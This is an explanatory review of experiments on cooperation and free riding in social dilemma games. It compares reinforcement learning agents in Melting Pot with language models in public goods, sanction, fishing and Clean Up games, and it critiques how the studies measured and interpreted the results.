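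| Company | Selfish agents | Agents with shared rewards | Selfish agent trained in this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bots | 0 | 37–189 | – |
| Three bots that never clean | 0 | 4–28 | 0 |
| Four bots that mostly clean | 92–331 | 291–380 | 723 |
| Four bots that take turns, cleaning first | 39–181 | 123–185 | 386 |
| Four bots that take turns, eating first | 29–126 | 90–159 | 226 |
| One bot that cleans if another player does | 36–77 | 125–251 | 160 |
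| Two bots that clean if two other players do | 54–134 | 151–272 | 256 |

The figures are apples per trained agent in a 1,000-step episode, and each range covers the three algorithms. A high score doesn't always mean that the agents cooperated, because when four bots do the cleaning, the agents score best by eating apples and not cleaning.

Three free riders lowered the scores of agents with shared rewards by 74% to 91%, depending on the algorithm. Selfish agents scored zero even in groups without free riders, so they had no score to lose.

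*Melting Pot 2.0*, which has the same test, explains why agents should keep cleaning. If all four agents clean at the same time, the apples grow so fast that the three free riders can't eat them all before the cleaners get back. If the cleaners went to the orchard in protest, the river would stay dirty and everyone would go hungry. But cleaning works only if several agents do it together, and the selfish agent trained in this test never learned to do that. In the later version, too, it did no better than an agent moving at random.

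The drop in scores may have causes other than agents giving up on free riders. The bots ate some of the apples, and fewer agents were left to clean. If pollution is already near the threshold, a small cut in cleaning can also stop nearly all apple growth.

The agents may also have depended on particular team-mates. For each test, the researchers drew four agents at random from the seven that had trained together, and they could draw the same agent more than once. If two of the seven had done all the cleaning during training, about a quarter of the test groups would contain no cleaner.

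Another test supports this explanation. The researchers filled all seven places with copies of a single trained agent. Agents with shared rewards scored only 14 to 21, which for two of the three algorithms was worse than playing with three free riders. An agent that relies on others to clean does badly among its own copies, and so does one that cleans all the time and leaves the eating to others. Much of the loss in the free rider test may therefore come from a division of labour that broke down when the team changed. Testing the same four agents with three bots that neither cleaned nor ate would show how much of the loss comes from the free riders taking apples or from the agents reacting to the free riders.

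Bots that take turns switch between cleaning and eating every 250 steps, so they free ride only part of the time. If they eat first, an agent that stops cleaning for good after meeting a free rider will miss the help that comes later. All the algorithms scored lower when the bots ate first than when they cleaned first. But this may just be because the apples started growing later, so it doesn't show that the agents retaliated.

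### Bots that clean if others do

Some bots are conditional cooperators. One type cleans as long as at least one other player is cleaning, and a more suspicious type requires two. Both types add a worker to a group that has started cleaning but give no help to a group of free riders. Once two agents have started a pair of suspicious bots cleaning, one agent can stop cleaning, because each bot still sees two others at work.

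With all three algorithms, agents with shared rewards did better with one conditional bot than among themselves. Selfish agents also improved, from zero to between 36 and 77, but they had probably not learned to lead. Agents that moved at random scored 42 with two suspicious bots and almost nothing without them, so a little accidental cleaning seems to be enough to get the bots to start cleaning.

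The river usually needs only two cleaners, but a suspicious bot won't clean unless two others do. In a group with one such bot, an agent cleaning alongside the bot and one other may reasonably decide that a third cleaner is unnecessary and go back to the orchard. The bot then leaves too, and the one remaining cleaner can't keep up with the pollution. The group does better if all three keep cleaning.

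### Bots that take too much

Melting Pot also tests agents against bots that overharvest a common-pool resource. In Commons Harvest, an eaten apple grows back faster if there are other apples nearby, and a patch that loses its last apple is gone for the rest of the episode. In tests on the open version, Melting Pot replaces two or six of the 16 players with bots that strip the patches and often zap other players.

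| Overharvesting bots | Selfish agents | Agents with shared rewards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 51–66 |
| Two | 16 | 16–25 |
| Six | 16–17 | 6–13 |

The bots made almost no difference to selfish agents, which already destroyed the patches. Groups made up only of agents that moved at random did better, with 30 apples each. Agents with shared rewards had learned restraint, and two bots were enough to reduce their harvest by about two thirds. With six bots, they did worse than the selfish agents because the bots took the apples they spared. Some of the loss may also come from the zapping.

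Two overharvesting bots among 16 players come much closer to spoiling a group than one selfish person in a human token game. An overharvester can ruin a patch for good, which a free rider in the token game can't do, so much of the damage is direct and happens even if everyone else keeps harvesting with restraint. The researchers' solution is to zap the bots whenever they come too close to a patch. *Melting Pot 2.0* adds a test with overharvesters that never zap, which should be easier to keep away.

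This defence is easier in another version of the game, where the apples grow in walled rooms that a single agent can guard. The best selfish agents collected 99 apples each with no bots in the group, 97 with two and 91 with six. The bots in this version are also less destructive than those in the open one, because they spare the apples when they control a room. The selfish agents' behaviour changes too. An agent that can keep others out has a reason to leave some apples on its trees, since it will eat what grows back.

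## Language models in the token game

Before each round of the token game, a program sends the language model a prompt with the rules, the results of earlier rounds and a request for a contribution. The model replies with a number and often a sentence or two of justification. The program then works out everyone's earnings and adds them to the next prompt. Some models contribute nearly everything and others free ride, but few start with high contributions and gradually lower them, as people do.

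### Whether a model learns from its prompt

The model's weights don't change during the game, so in reinforcement learning terms its policy is fixed and the history in the prompt is part of its observation. The model carries nothing over to the next game unless someone puts notes about the last one into the prompt.

A model with a fixed policy can still appear to learn. It may respond to the earnings in its prompt, as a payoff-based learner would, or to the others' contributions, as a conditional cooperator would. The prompt usually shows both, so these explanations are as hard to tell apart as they are in people. Andreoni's restart helps distinguish them only if the old rounds stay in the prompt. If the program deletes them, the model receives its first prompt again, and contributions should return to their first-round level whatever made them fall.

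### Seven copies of one model

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted the experiment in which Gürerk and colleagues let people choose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. In each round, each copy chose a group and then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. In the sanctioning group, it could also spend up to 20 further tokens to punish or reward other members. Each token spent on punishment took three tokens from the target, and each token spent on a reward gave the target one.

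The program multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and shared them among that group's members only, so the marginal per capita return depended on the size of the group. It was 0.23 if all seven copies were in one group and 0.8 in a group of two. A copy alone in its group would gain by contributing, because it would get back 1.6 for each token.

The researchers tested four ordinary models and five versions of what they call reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The versions of o3-mini differ in how much reasoning effort the user requests.

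| Model | Average contribution | Decisions to give 5 tokens or fewer | Decisions to join the sanctioning group | Contributions over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% | Rise or stay high |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | Rise or stay high |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | Rise or stay high |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | Rise or stay high |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | Swing up and down |
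| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | Hardly change |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | Hardly change |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | Swing up and down |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | Fall towards zero |

The third column counts decisions, not agents, that met the researchers' looser threshold for free riding, which was giving 5 tokens or fewer. The seven copies of o1-mini made 525 decisions over five runs, and 69% of those decisions met the threshold.

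Only o1-mini showed contribution decay. Its copies also left the sanctioning group as their contributions fell. The two steadier versions of o3-mini kept giving about half their tokens whatever happened.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare these results with an average contribution of 18.3 tokens by people, which only Llama-3.3-70B matched. The human average probably covers only the sanctioning group, since contributions in the other group collapsed. Nearly 93% of people had joined the sanctioning group by the end, and three of the four ordinary models also chose it almost every time.

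### The reasons models gave

The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the justifications that models wrote beside their choices into 15 categories, and a justification could fit more than one. Among the four ordinary models, 92% of the reasons for a contribution appealed to cooperation, compared with 28% for o1-mini. Of o1-mini's reasons, 28% openly mentioned free riding and 36% appealed to equilibrium or rational self-interest.

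But 85% of the ordinary models' reasons also mentioned raising their own payoff. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, wrote that giving all 20 tokens would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". In a group of seven, giving 20 tokens instead of none lowers the giver's payoff by about 15.4. Unless rewards from other members make up that loss, this is the same mistake that many people made in Lausanne. Llama did mention rewards as a possible benefit. Some of the cooperation may therefore come from misunderstanding the payoffs, or from correctly guessing that rewards would follow, rather than from concern for the group.

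A model's stated reason may also have little to do with how it chose its number. The categories describe what models wrote, which is weaker evidence than a change in behaviour when the payoffs change.

### Whether reasoning causes free riding

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models often fail to sustain cooperation where ordinary models succeed. The difference is large, but it doesn't show that reasoning is the cause. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and they differed from the others in much of their training. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini on high effort each come from a single run, with seven copies of the model reacting to one another.

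The experiment's cleanest comparison is between the three versions of o3-mini, because they are the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Average contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. The share of very low contributions fell from 7% to zero, then rose to 30%. If reasoning by itself caused free riding, more effort should have lowered contributions.

Two of the same researchers later worked on *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which revises the claim. The study tested six models in a three-player game where each player either contributed or didn't, with a marginal per capita return of 0.5. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. When the game lasted one round, all the models except the older GPT-4o nearly always contributed nothing. The average payoff was 1.02 points, compared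 with 1 if everyone free rides and 1.5 if everyone contributes. Gemini free rode even when the researchers told it to answer without reasoning.

So a recent model doesn't need to reason at length before it free rides. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that this is because developers now train all their models on reasoning written by earlier ones. A simpler explanation is that the researchers instructed each model to maximise its own points, which requires giving nothing in a one-round game. The earlier experiment gave its models no goal.

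Some better evidence that reasoning matters comes from another game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested the small model Qwen3-8B, which cooperated in every round. Adding an instruction to think step by step, with nothing else changed, lowered its cooperation by 99 percentage points.

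Models that free ride in a single round can still cooperate when they expect to meet again. When Tewolde and colleagues gave each game an 80% chance of continuing after every round, the average payoff rose by about a third of the possible gain, to 1.17. It reached 1.44 when models could propose, vote on and accept contracts that made players pay each other for particular actions. In a simulation where users gradually switched to better-performing models, repetition alone brought payoffs to almost 1.5. The models' stated reasons were still mostly about their own earnings.

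These models date from 2025 at the latest, and those in the experiment with seven copies date from 2024 and early 2025. The results may not hold for the more capable models released since.

### Whether contributions decline

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared models with people round by round. The models were six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Groups of four copies of a model played ten rounds with the Zurich payoffs. Teo ran 360 combinations of model size, sampling randomness, numerical precision, type of training and prompt wording.

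The comparison data came from 96 people in St. Gallen, whose contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The models' average contributions rose at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round. Contributions fell in a few combinations, all using the 3-billion-parameter model with competitive wording, and the steepest decline was 0.63 tokens per round.

Teo explains this with level-*k* theory, which classifies players by how many steps ahead they reason. The standard example is a game in which everyone tries to guess two thirds of the average guess. A player who expects an average of 50 will guess 33, and one who expects others to reason that far will guess 22. In Teo's account, a model has a fixed depth of reasoning that depends on its size. It recalls a response suited to the type of game and doesn't revise it as play goes on.

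The best support for this comes from changes to how the game ends. The largest model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had an 80% chance of continuing after each round than when it had a fixed length. But when the prompt announced the final round, the model gave its usual amount at four of the five sampling settings, whereas people usually cut back at the end. Teo notes that larger models in another benchmark stopped cooperating in the last round, so the failure to cut back may be a limit of small models.

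Reasoning depth fits the token game badly, however, because a self-interested player should give nothing after even one step of reasoning. Teo instead measured depth by how strongly a model matched others' contributions, although closer matching is not a step towards the selfish answer. When told what the other three would give, the largest model gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token in their average, much like human conditional cooperators. The smallest of the three models in this test gave only 0.12 to 0.23 more.

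Flat or rising contributions also do not prove that a model ignores the others. Suppose each player gives 6 tokens plus half of what the others gave on average in the last round. If everyone starts at 8, contributions rise to 10, then 11, then 11.5, and settle at 12. If the players instead respond like the average Zurich player, contributions fall to 1.7. The two groups differ mainly in how much they give unconditionally, and both respond to others in every round.

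Using copies of one model may also hide a decline in contributions, because copies that give about the same amount seldom give less than the others expect. In the Zurich simulations, differences between players kept contributions falling in the last rounds, while contributions from identical players levelled off.

Bin Tareaf found a similar lack of decline in more model families. Groups of four played ten rounds, again with the Zurich payoffs. Eleven small models had enough runs to compare:

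| Player | Contribution in round 1 | Contribution in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Human benchmark | 50% | 15% |
| Programmed conditional cooperators | 48% | 7% |
| Gemma2-9B | 50% | 99% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 55% | 97% |
| Mistral-7B | 54% | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | 0% |

Eight of the eleven models started within ten percentage points of the human benchmark, but none was that close by round 10. Seven ended higher than they began, three didn't change, and only Qwen3-32B, which started low, declined.

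Bin Tareaf also ran a simple payoff-based learner, a program that repeats an action more often the more that action has earned. Its contributions fell by only three percentage points, evidently because it was too slow to learn to free ride in ten rounds. Small groups of people who saw only their payoffs, however, gave much less by round 16. A flat curve over ten rounds is therefore weak evidence about whether a player learns from its earnings.

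*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) found a decline in contributions much like the one seen in people. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, an agent either contributed 10 points or kept them, with multipliers of 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9. Contribution rates started at about 40% to 60% and fell over the game. As with people, higher multipliers led to higher contribution rates. By the last rounds, the three agents mostly made the same choice, usually to contribute nothing.

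But the researchers had assigned the agents cooperative or selfish personalities. Agents told to be selfish contributed at most about 2% of the time, so the starting average probably depends on how many agents received that instruction. The later fall in that average may be more informative, since the instructions didn't change during the game.

GPT-4o's contributions varied widely with the set-up. In the game with sanctions, they rose or stayed high, and it always gave more than 5 tokens. It gave less and less in the three-player game, and in the one-round game of Tewolde and colleagues it gave nothing about 80% of the time. These studies didn't all use the same release of GPT-4o, but calling a model "cooperative" only makes sense for a particular game and prompt.

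### Rewards and punishments

In the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, people who could both punish and reward punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave. In the version with seven copies, every model rewarded more often than it punished. The ordinary models punished between zero and 0.5 times per reward, and the reasoning models between 0.08 and 0.88 times.

A reward moves a token from one member to another and leaves the group's total unchanged, while a punishment reduces the total by four tokens. Groups of o3-mini agents on high effort contributed enough to earn about 47.5 tokens per agent per round before sanctions. After sanctions they had 37, less than the 40 each agent would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

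Punishment also failed to raise contributions in Teo's experiment. Each copy could pay one token to take three from another member, up to ten times per member. In people, this option raises final-round contributions by about twelve tokens. In the models it lowered them slightly at every size:

| Model size (billion parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Extra punishment points per extra token the target gave |
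|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

Three of the six models mostly punished high contributors. In groups of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an agent that gave 10 tokens more than another could expect about six more punishment points, which would cost it 18 tokens. Only the largest model clearly punished low contributors more, as people usually do. Punishment by the other two models hardly depended on contributions.

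Some people also punish generous players, often in retaliation for being punished themselves. Teo found almost no link between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next. Two of the models already punished high contributors in round 1, when there was nothing to retaliate against. The 7-billion-parameter model did change its targets, punishing low contributors in round 1 but high contributors over the game as a whole.

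Misdirected punishment can't fully explain the lower contributions. The 3-billion-parameter model punished high and low contributors about equally, and its contributions fell the most, by 2.3 tokens. Teo attributes the effect to the cost of the sanctions, because calling them "deductions", "fees", "points" or "punishment" made no consistent difference. But the wording could matter a lot for a single model. The 14-billion-parameter model gave 5.9 tokens in the last round when the prompt used "points" and 10.7 when it used "punishment", a bigger difference than adding sanctions made. The program also counted unreadable answers as zero punishment, so the models may have punished more than the results show.

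Bin Tareaf found that punishment significantly lowered final contributions in four of nine models, by up to 53% of the endowment. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent the most on punishment. The two models that never punished kept giving the same amount. One of them, Qwen3-8B, gave its whole endowment in every round, so it had no free riders to punish.

### The wording of the prompt

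An accurate description of the game can still favour one choice. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) uses a prompt which explains that the group earns more when contributions are high and that everyone is then better off than if they all keep their tokens, but not that each player earns more by keeping them. A model might therefore treat contributing as the correct answer.

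Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave the models no explicit goal, but their prompt told models to "reason deeply about the best strategy", and the sample history showed an agent its rank. A ranking may encourage a model to try to beat the others, which in the token game means giving less.

They tested other wordings and payoffs on two models, with one run each. A story about a community project hardly affected Llama-3.3-70B, but it reduced the share of o1-mini's decisions to give 5 tokens or fewer from 69% to 46%. The researchers call the patterns largely consistent, which is true of the ranking of the two models but not of how much o1-mini free rode. When they changed the endowment from 20 tokens to 10 or 40, o1-mini still gave only 5 or 6 on average. They kept the free-riding limit at 5 tokens, so giving half of a 10-token endowment counted as free riding.

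In Teo's experiment, large models gave less when the prompt described the other players as rivals, while small models gave more, probably because they didn't understand the wording. Huynh and colleagues found that contributions usually fell faster in Vietnamese than in English under the same rules.

Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models that Bin Tareaf tested, gave 21 percentage points more of its endowment when the prompt described its character in a table instead of a sentence. Most changes of format had no significant effect, but changes of content, such as giving the model a selfish character, often did.

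### Remembered experiments

A model may also recognise the experiment. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), researchers asked models how much of $100 to put into a public pot, and one replied that this was a classic scenario "often called a 'Public Goods Game'". Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues named the game in the first sentence of their prompt. A model trained on the literature could then recall what people did, or what a rational player should do according to theory.

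These memories would lead to different behaviour. A model that copied the average person would start by contributing about half its tokens and then give less, and it would contribute more once punishment was available. Most of the models above do neither, so they aren't simply repeating the human results. A model that reproduced the theoretical answer would give nothing, as the newest ones did in the one-round game. Tewolde and colleagues left out the game's name and labelled the choices A0 and A1, but they stated the payoffs, so a model could have recognised the game or worked out the answer.

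A model that contributes about 50% in the first round may not be repeating human behaviour learned from its training data. Two of Bin Tareaf's models gave exactly half in the first round of every run, as they would if they simply picked the middle of the scale, whereas people average about half because some give everything, some give nothing and many give amounts in between.

Bin Tareaf asked models separately whether they recognised each game, and their answers didn't predict how they played. A better test of whether models rely on memory is to change the payoffs so that the familiar behaviour no longer benefits the player. In a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma where cooperating always earned more, Qwen3-32B cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. Defecting gained it nothing, so it was probably repeating a remembered pattern in which players defect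 at the end.

One could run the same test in the token game by raising the marginal per capita return above 1, so that both selfish and generous models should contribute everything. A model that still gives half, or stops contributing in the last round, would probably be relying on memory or habit.

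## Language model agents that learn to stop cleaning

A language model whose weights don't change can still learn from one game to the next if it keeps notes. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) had teams of language model agents play a harder version of Clean Up five times on the same map and write themselves lessons after each trial. Most teams soon learned how to clean the river, but several then cleaned less in later trials and ate fewer apples.

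### Five trials on one map

As in the original game, apples grow only while the river is clean enough, and an agent scores points only for the apples it eats. Each trial lasts up to 400 steps and starts with a fully polluted river.

The agents first have to work out how to clean. Waste comes in five colours and three shades. An agent must turn dark waste into medium, medium into light and light into water, with a different tool for each step. It makes a tool by picking up two basic tools in the right order. Four kinds of basic tool give 16 ordered pairs, of which seven work. One lightens dark waste, one lightens medium waste, and the other five each clear light waste of one colour. The seven effects can be assigned to the 16 pairs in about 58 million ways. A model may recognise the game, since the prompt calls it Clean Up, but it can't recall the right pairs from its training data.

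The agents can't talk to each other or see each other's scores, and each sees only the part of the map around it. The map and the tool rules stay the same for all five trials. Between trials, an agent keeps a record of what its shots did, a summary of what it did and saw in each trial, and a short list of lessons and plans. A program writes the first two, and the agent writes the third.

Guo and colleagues tested eight models, each in teams of five copies. Each model played on three seeds, meaning three combinations of a map and a set of tool rules.

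| Model | Cells cleared or lightened in the first 50 steps, trial 1 | The same, average of trials 2–5 | Total cleaning from trial 2 to trial 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 37 | Falls slightly |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6 | 21 | Stays high |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1 | 21 | Falls slightly |
| GPT-6-Sol | 6 | 18 | Falls noticeably |
| GPT-6-Luna | 3 | 16 | Falls noticeably |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 | 15 | Falls noticeably |
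| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6 | 10 | Falls noticeably |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0 | 8 | Rises |

The four teams whose cleaning fell noticeably earned less in later trials, as did GLM-5.3-Flash. Earnings for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B held steady or rose.

These teams had already cleaned the river and kept a record of the tools that worked, so forgetting how to clean can't explain why they cut back. Chance is harder to rule out. The comparison starts at trial 2 because the agents were still learning the tools in trial 1, but for several models trial 2 was also the best trial. With three seeds per model, a lucky trial 2 could make the later trials look like a decline. Luck is less likely to have produced the same pattern in four models.

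### Counting the cleaners

To measure how widely a team shares the work, Guo and colleagues calculate the effective number of cleaners:

effective number = 1 ÷ Σ*s*²

Here *s* is each agent's share of the team's cleaning. Suppose the five shares are 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0. The sum of their squares is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44, and 1 ÷ 0.44 is about 2.3. Three agents cleaned, but the work was as concentrated as if 2.3 agents had shared it equally. The measure is 5 if all five agents clean the same amount and 1 if a single agent does all of it.

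Cleaning fell over the trials for nearly every model, including Claude Opus 5.5, whose agents shared the work most widely. It rose only for Qwen3.5-4B, probably because more of that model's agents were learning to use the tools.

A fall doesn't show that anyone is free riding, because the measure ignores how much the team cleans altogether. These are invented examples:

| Tiles cleared by each agent | Total | Effective number of cleaners |
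|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 100 | 5 |
| 60, 20, 20, 0, 0 | 100 | 2.3 |
| 30, 10, 10, 0, 0 | 50 | 2.3 |
| 120, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 200 | 2.5 |

A team that moves from the first row to the second has divided up the work without cleaning less. If it moves to the third row, two agents have stopped cleaning and the others haven't made up for them. In the last row, the number has halved although no agent has cleaned less. Guo and colleagues therefore also look at total cleaning. They interpret the results for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B as specialisation, and those for the four teams that cleaned and earned less as free riding.

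Another weakness of the measure in this version of the game is that it counts only the tiles an agent clears, which leaves out the work of lightening dark and medium waste. In one trial, a GPT-6-Sol agent saw one teammate clear 12 light tiles while a second lightened 11 medium tiles and a third lightened 4 dark ones. This chain of three workers has one effective cleaner if only cleared tiles are counted, but about 2.6 if every useful shot is counted. Some of the apparent concentration may therefore come from agents specialising in different shades.

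High total cleaning doesn't rule out free riding either. On one map, a GPT-6-Luna agent ate 39 apples in the second trial without firing a shot, while a teammate cleared 49 cells, spent 114 steps in or beside the river and ate nothing. The team had divided its labour, but only one side was rewarded. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) reports the same split among selfish reinforcement learners in a two-agent Clean Up, and describes it both as a division of labour and as a cleaner with a free rider.

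### From watching others clean to relying on them

The lessons the agents wrote suggest how they came to stop cleaning. One GPT-6-Sol agent ate 12 apples in the first trial and 44 in the second, when it left the cleaning to others, and it recorded the comparison. The GPT-6-Luna agent that ate 39 apples had seen others clear 25 cells and wrote, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

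An agent sees how many apples it ate but not how many would have grown if it had cleaned too. After a good trial, it can easily credit the harvest to its own picking. If several teammates draw the same conclusion from the same trial, nobody is left to clean. This seems to have happened to another GPT-6-Sol agent. It had eaten 10 apples in the first trial and 15 in the second without clearing any waste, and had decided to let three named teammates clean. At step 116 of the third trial, it found no apples in the orchard and all four teammates standing there. It then walked back towards the river with a tool for dark waste.

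These agents cleaned less because others were cleaning, unlike human conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do. This can be sensible for a selfish player in Clean Up, since another cleaner adds little once the river is clean enough.

The notes are better evidence than an explanation written after the fact, because each agent rereads its lessons at every step of the next trial, so they can affect what it does. But the same prompt also contains the program's summaries of earlier trials, so an agent without notes might have reached the same decision. Guo and colleagues quote a handful of lessons from several hundred lists and don't count how many agents wrote something similar. Agents' behaviour also didn't always match what they wrote. A GLM-5.3-Flash agent planned to make a tool quickly and clear a particular stretch of river in the third trial, but cleared nothing. A Claude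 Opus 5.5 agent concluded that "harvesting pays more than extra cleaning", yet teams of that model kept cleaning.

Some agents also stop cleaning because they lack skill. One GPT-6-Sol agent decided to leave most of the cleaning to three teammates after firing eight shots that cleared nothing. An agent learns a tool's effect only from its own shots, so one that stops shooting stays a poor cleaner. In later trials, agents that knew two or three working tools cleaned about 15.6 cells per 100 steps spent cleaning and making tools, compared with 9.3 for those that knew one. Leaving the job to better cleaners may therefore be efficient as well as selfish.

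To test whether the notes cause free riding, an experimenter would have to change only the notes. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, did something similar with the record of past rounds in simpler games. In a three-player public goods game, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 75% of the time when it could see the last two rounds and 4% of the time when it could see 80. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated almost every time in both cases. In a trust game with 80 visible rounds, the researchers then replaced 78 of the rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so the record's content mattered, not only its length. *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026) also found that Gemini 2.0 Flash agents cooperated less and interpreted their memories more negatively as those memories grew longer.

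The same substitution might increase free riding in Clean Up, because it would add invented examples of hard-working teammates to the record. Agents in the trust game seem to defect because the record is full of defections, but some agents in Clean Up stopped cleaning because the record showed their teammates working hard. A better test would be to replace "others will clean" with "others have stopped" in an agent's lessons and check whether it goes back to the river.

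The agents also knew that the fifth trial was the last. If some cleaned early to encourage the others, they had less reason to do so as the last trial approached. Announcing five more trials on the same map, as Andreoni did with people, would help show whether this contributed to the decline.

### One willing cleaner among different models

Copies of one model may appear to cooperate when they are only following the same habit. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five models in a game where six players must fill a shared pool to avoid the risk of losing their savings. Four of the five contributed even when the risk was zero and contributing could only cost them money. Teams of different models show more about how an agent responds to partners unlike itself.

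Guo and colleagues formed such a team from one agent each of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Sol and three open models (Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash), again on three seeds. In the cleaning game, Claude's share of the work grew over the trials, while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped cleaning. The team still collected more apples than any team of copies of a single model, except Claude's. Claude earned far less than it had among its copies, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. Unlike the scripted free riders in Melting Pot, DeepSeek and Qwen could have resumed cleaning at any time. They had also cut back among their own copies, so Claude's cleaning may not have been the reason they cut back here.

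Guo and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that a single cooperative agent can sustain the public good to its own disadvantage. On one map, the Claude agent wrote after the third trial that three of its four teammates were lightening waste and that one of those three was also clearing it. The fourth never cleaned. If the shares of cleaning count only cleared tiles, they understate how much Claude's teammates helped.

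It is also unclear whether Claude made a sacrifice by cleaning. Its earnings in a team of copies show how much it benefits from better partners, but measuring a sacrifice requires knowing what it would have earned in the mixed team if it had stopped cleaning. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues told some GPT-6-Luna agents to care about the group and others to care only about their own score. A selfish agent earned more than a group-minded one when its four teammates were group-minded, but less when they were selfish, because apples grow only if someone cleans. An agent whose partners have nearly stopped cleaning may therefore earn the most by continuing.

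Choosing models by their earnings in this mixed team would still favour those that clean least. Huynh and colleagues simulated this kind of selection in their own game by having agents copy the models that earned more. In a population of six, all in one group, selection favoured the model that contributed least. In a population of 30 that formed groups at random, it favoured a model that gave exactly its fair share, provided the risk was moderate or high.

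Their game also gives a player less chance to rescue the group at the end. Six players who each give 2 units per round for ten rounds reach the target of 120 exactly. If one gives nothing in the last round, the pool holds 118 and the group fails. In the river game, another agent can clear the waste a few steps later.

### One restrained harvester

The same models also played OpenHarvest, a version of the common-pool game Commons Harvest, in which eaten apples grow back only near other apples. In OpenHarvest, the reward for eating an apple also depends on its colour and ripeness, and the agents have to learn these rewards by eating.

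Every team of copies of a single model exhausted the orchard before the trial ended. The Claude Opus 5.5 agents made it last much longer than the other teams did. After the first trial, one of them wrote, "Never take the last 3 of a patch." Their orchard lasted longest in the second trial and ran out sooner after that, as almost all of them came to think that the other agents, which were copies of the same model, would take whatever they spared.

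Claude's lead came at least as much from good timing as from the restraint that kept its orchard alive longer. Its agents earned 13.5 points on average, compared with 8.3 to 10.2 for the other models. They also earned 0.84 points per apple, compared with 0.61 to 0.73, because they more often waited until an apple was at its most valuable stage. Dividing average points by points per apple gives about 16 apples per Claude agent and about 14 per agent for each of the other models.

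In the mixed team, Claude's advantage disappeared. The orchard ran out as quickly as it had for the other models' own teams, and the Claude agent stopped leaving apples to regrow. "Apples held back mostly go to others," it wrote on one map. On another map, it had zapped the worst offender once or twice. A zap sends an agent back to its starting area for 12 steps, but this did not stop the offender.

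The two games end differently because other players can undo one agent's restraint but not its cleaning. Cleaning a cell of the river benefits everyone, and free riders can't make it dirty again. Waste returns slowly, so a few agents can keep up with it however many others do nothing. But if one agent spares an apple, another can eat it. When four others take all they can reach, one agent's restraint changes who eats the apple but hardly affects how many are left.

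The difference comes from the limit on how much each player can take, not from giving versus taking. When all the tokens in the token game start in the pool, each player can take at most 20, so whatever one player leaves stays there. The orchard has no such limit, so other players can take what one leaves.

A fishing game produced a similar result with other models. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, mixed DeepSeek-V3 agents, which fished sustainably when they played only with each other, with GPT-4o-mini agents, which did not. Five agents share a lake that starts with 100 tons of fish, and whatever they leave each month doubles, up to 100 tons. If four agents take 20 tons each and one takes 10, only 10 tons are left, and the lake starts the next month with 20. If four take 10 tons each and one takes 20, it starts the next month with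 80.

| Restrained agents (DeepSeek-V3) | Overfishing agents (GPT-4o-mini) | Average months before collapse (maximum 12) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 12 |

These agents could talk after each month's fishing, and the overfishers cut their catch once the others had explained the problem. The OpenHarvest agents couldn't talk to each other. Communication isn't always enough, though. A group of four restrained GPT-4 Turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted only 3.7 months.

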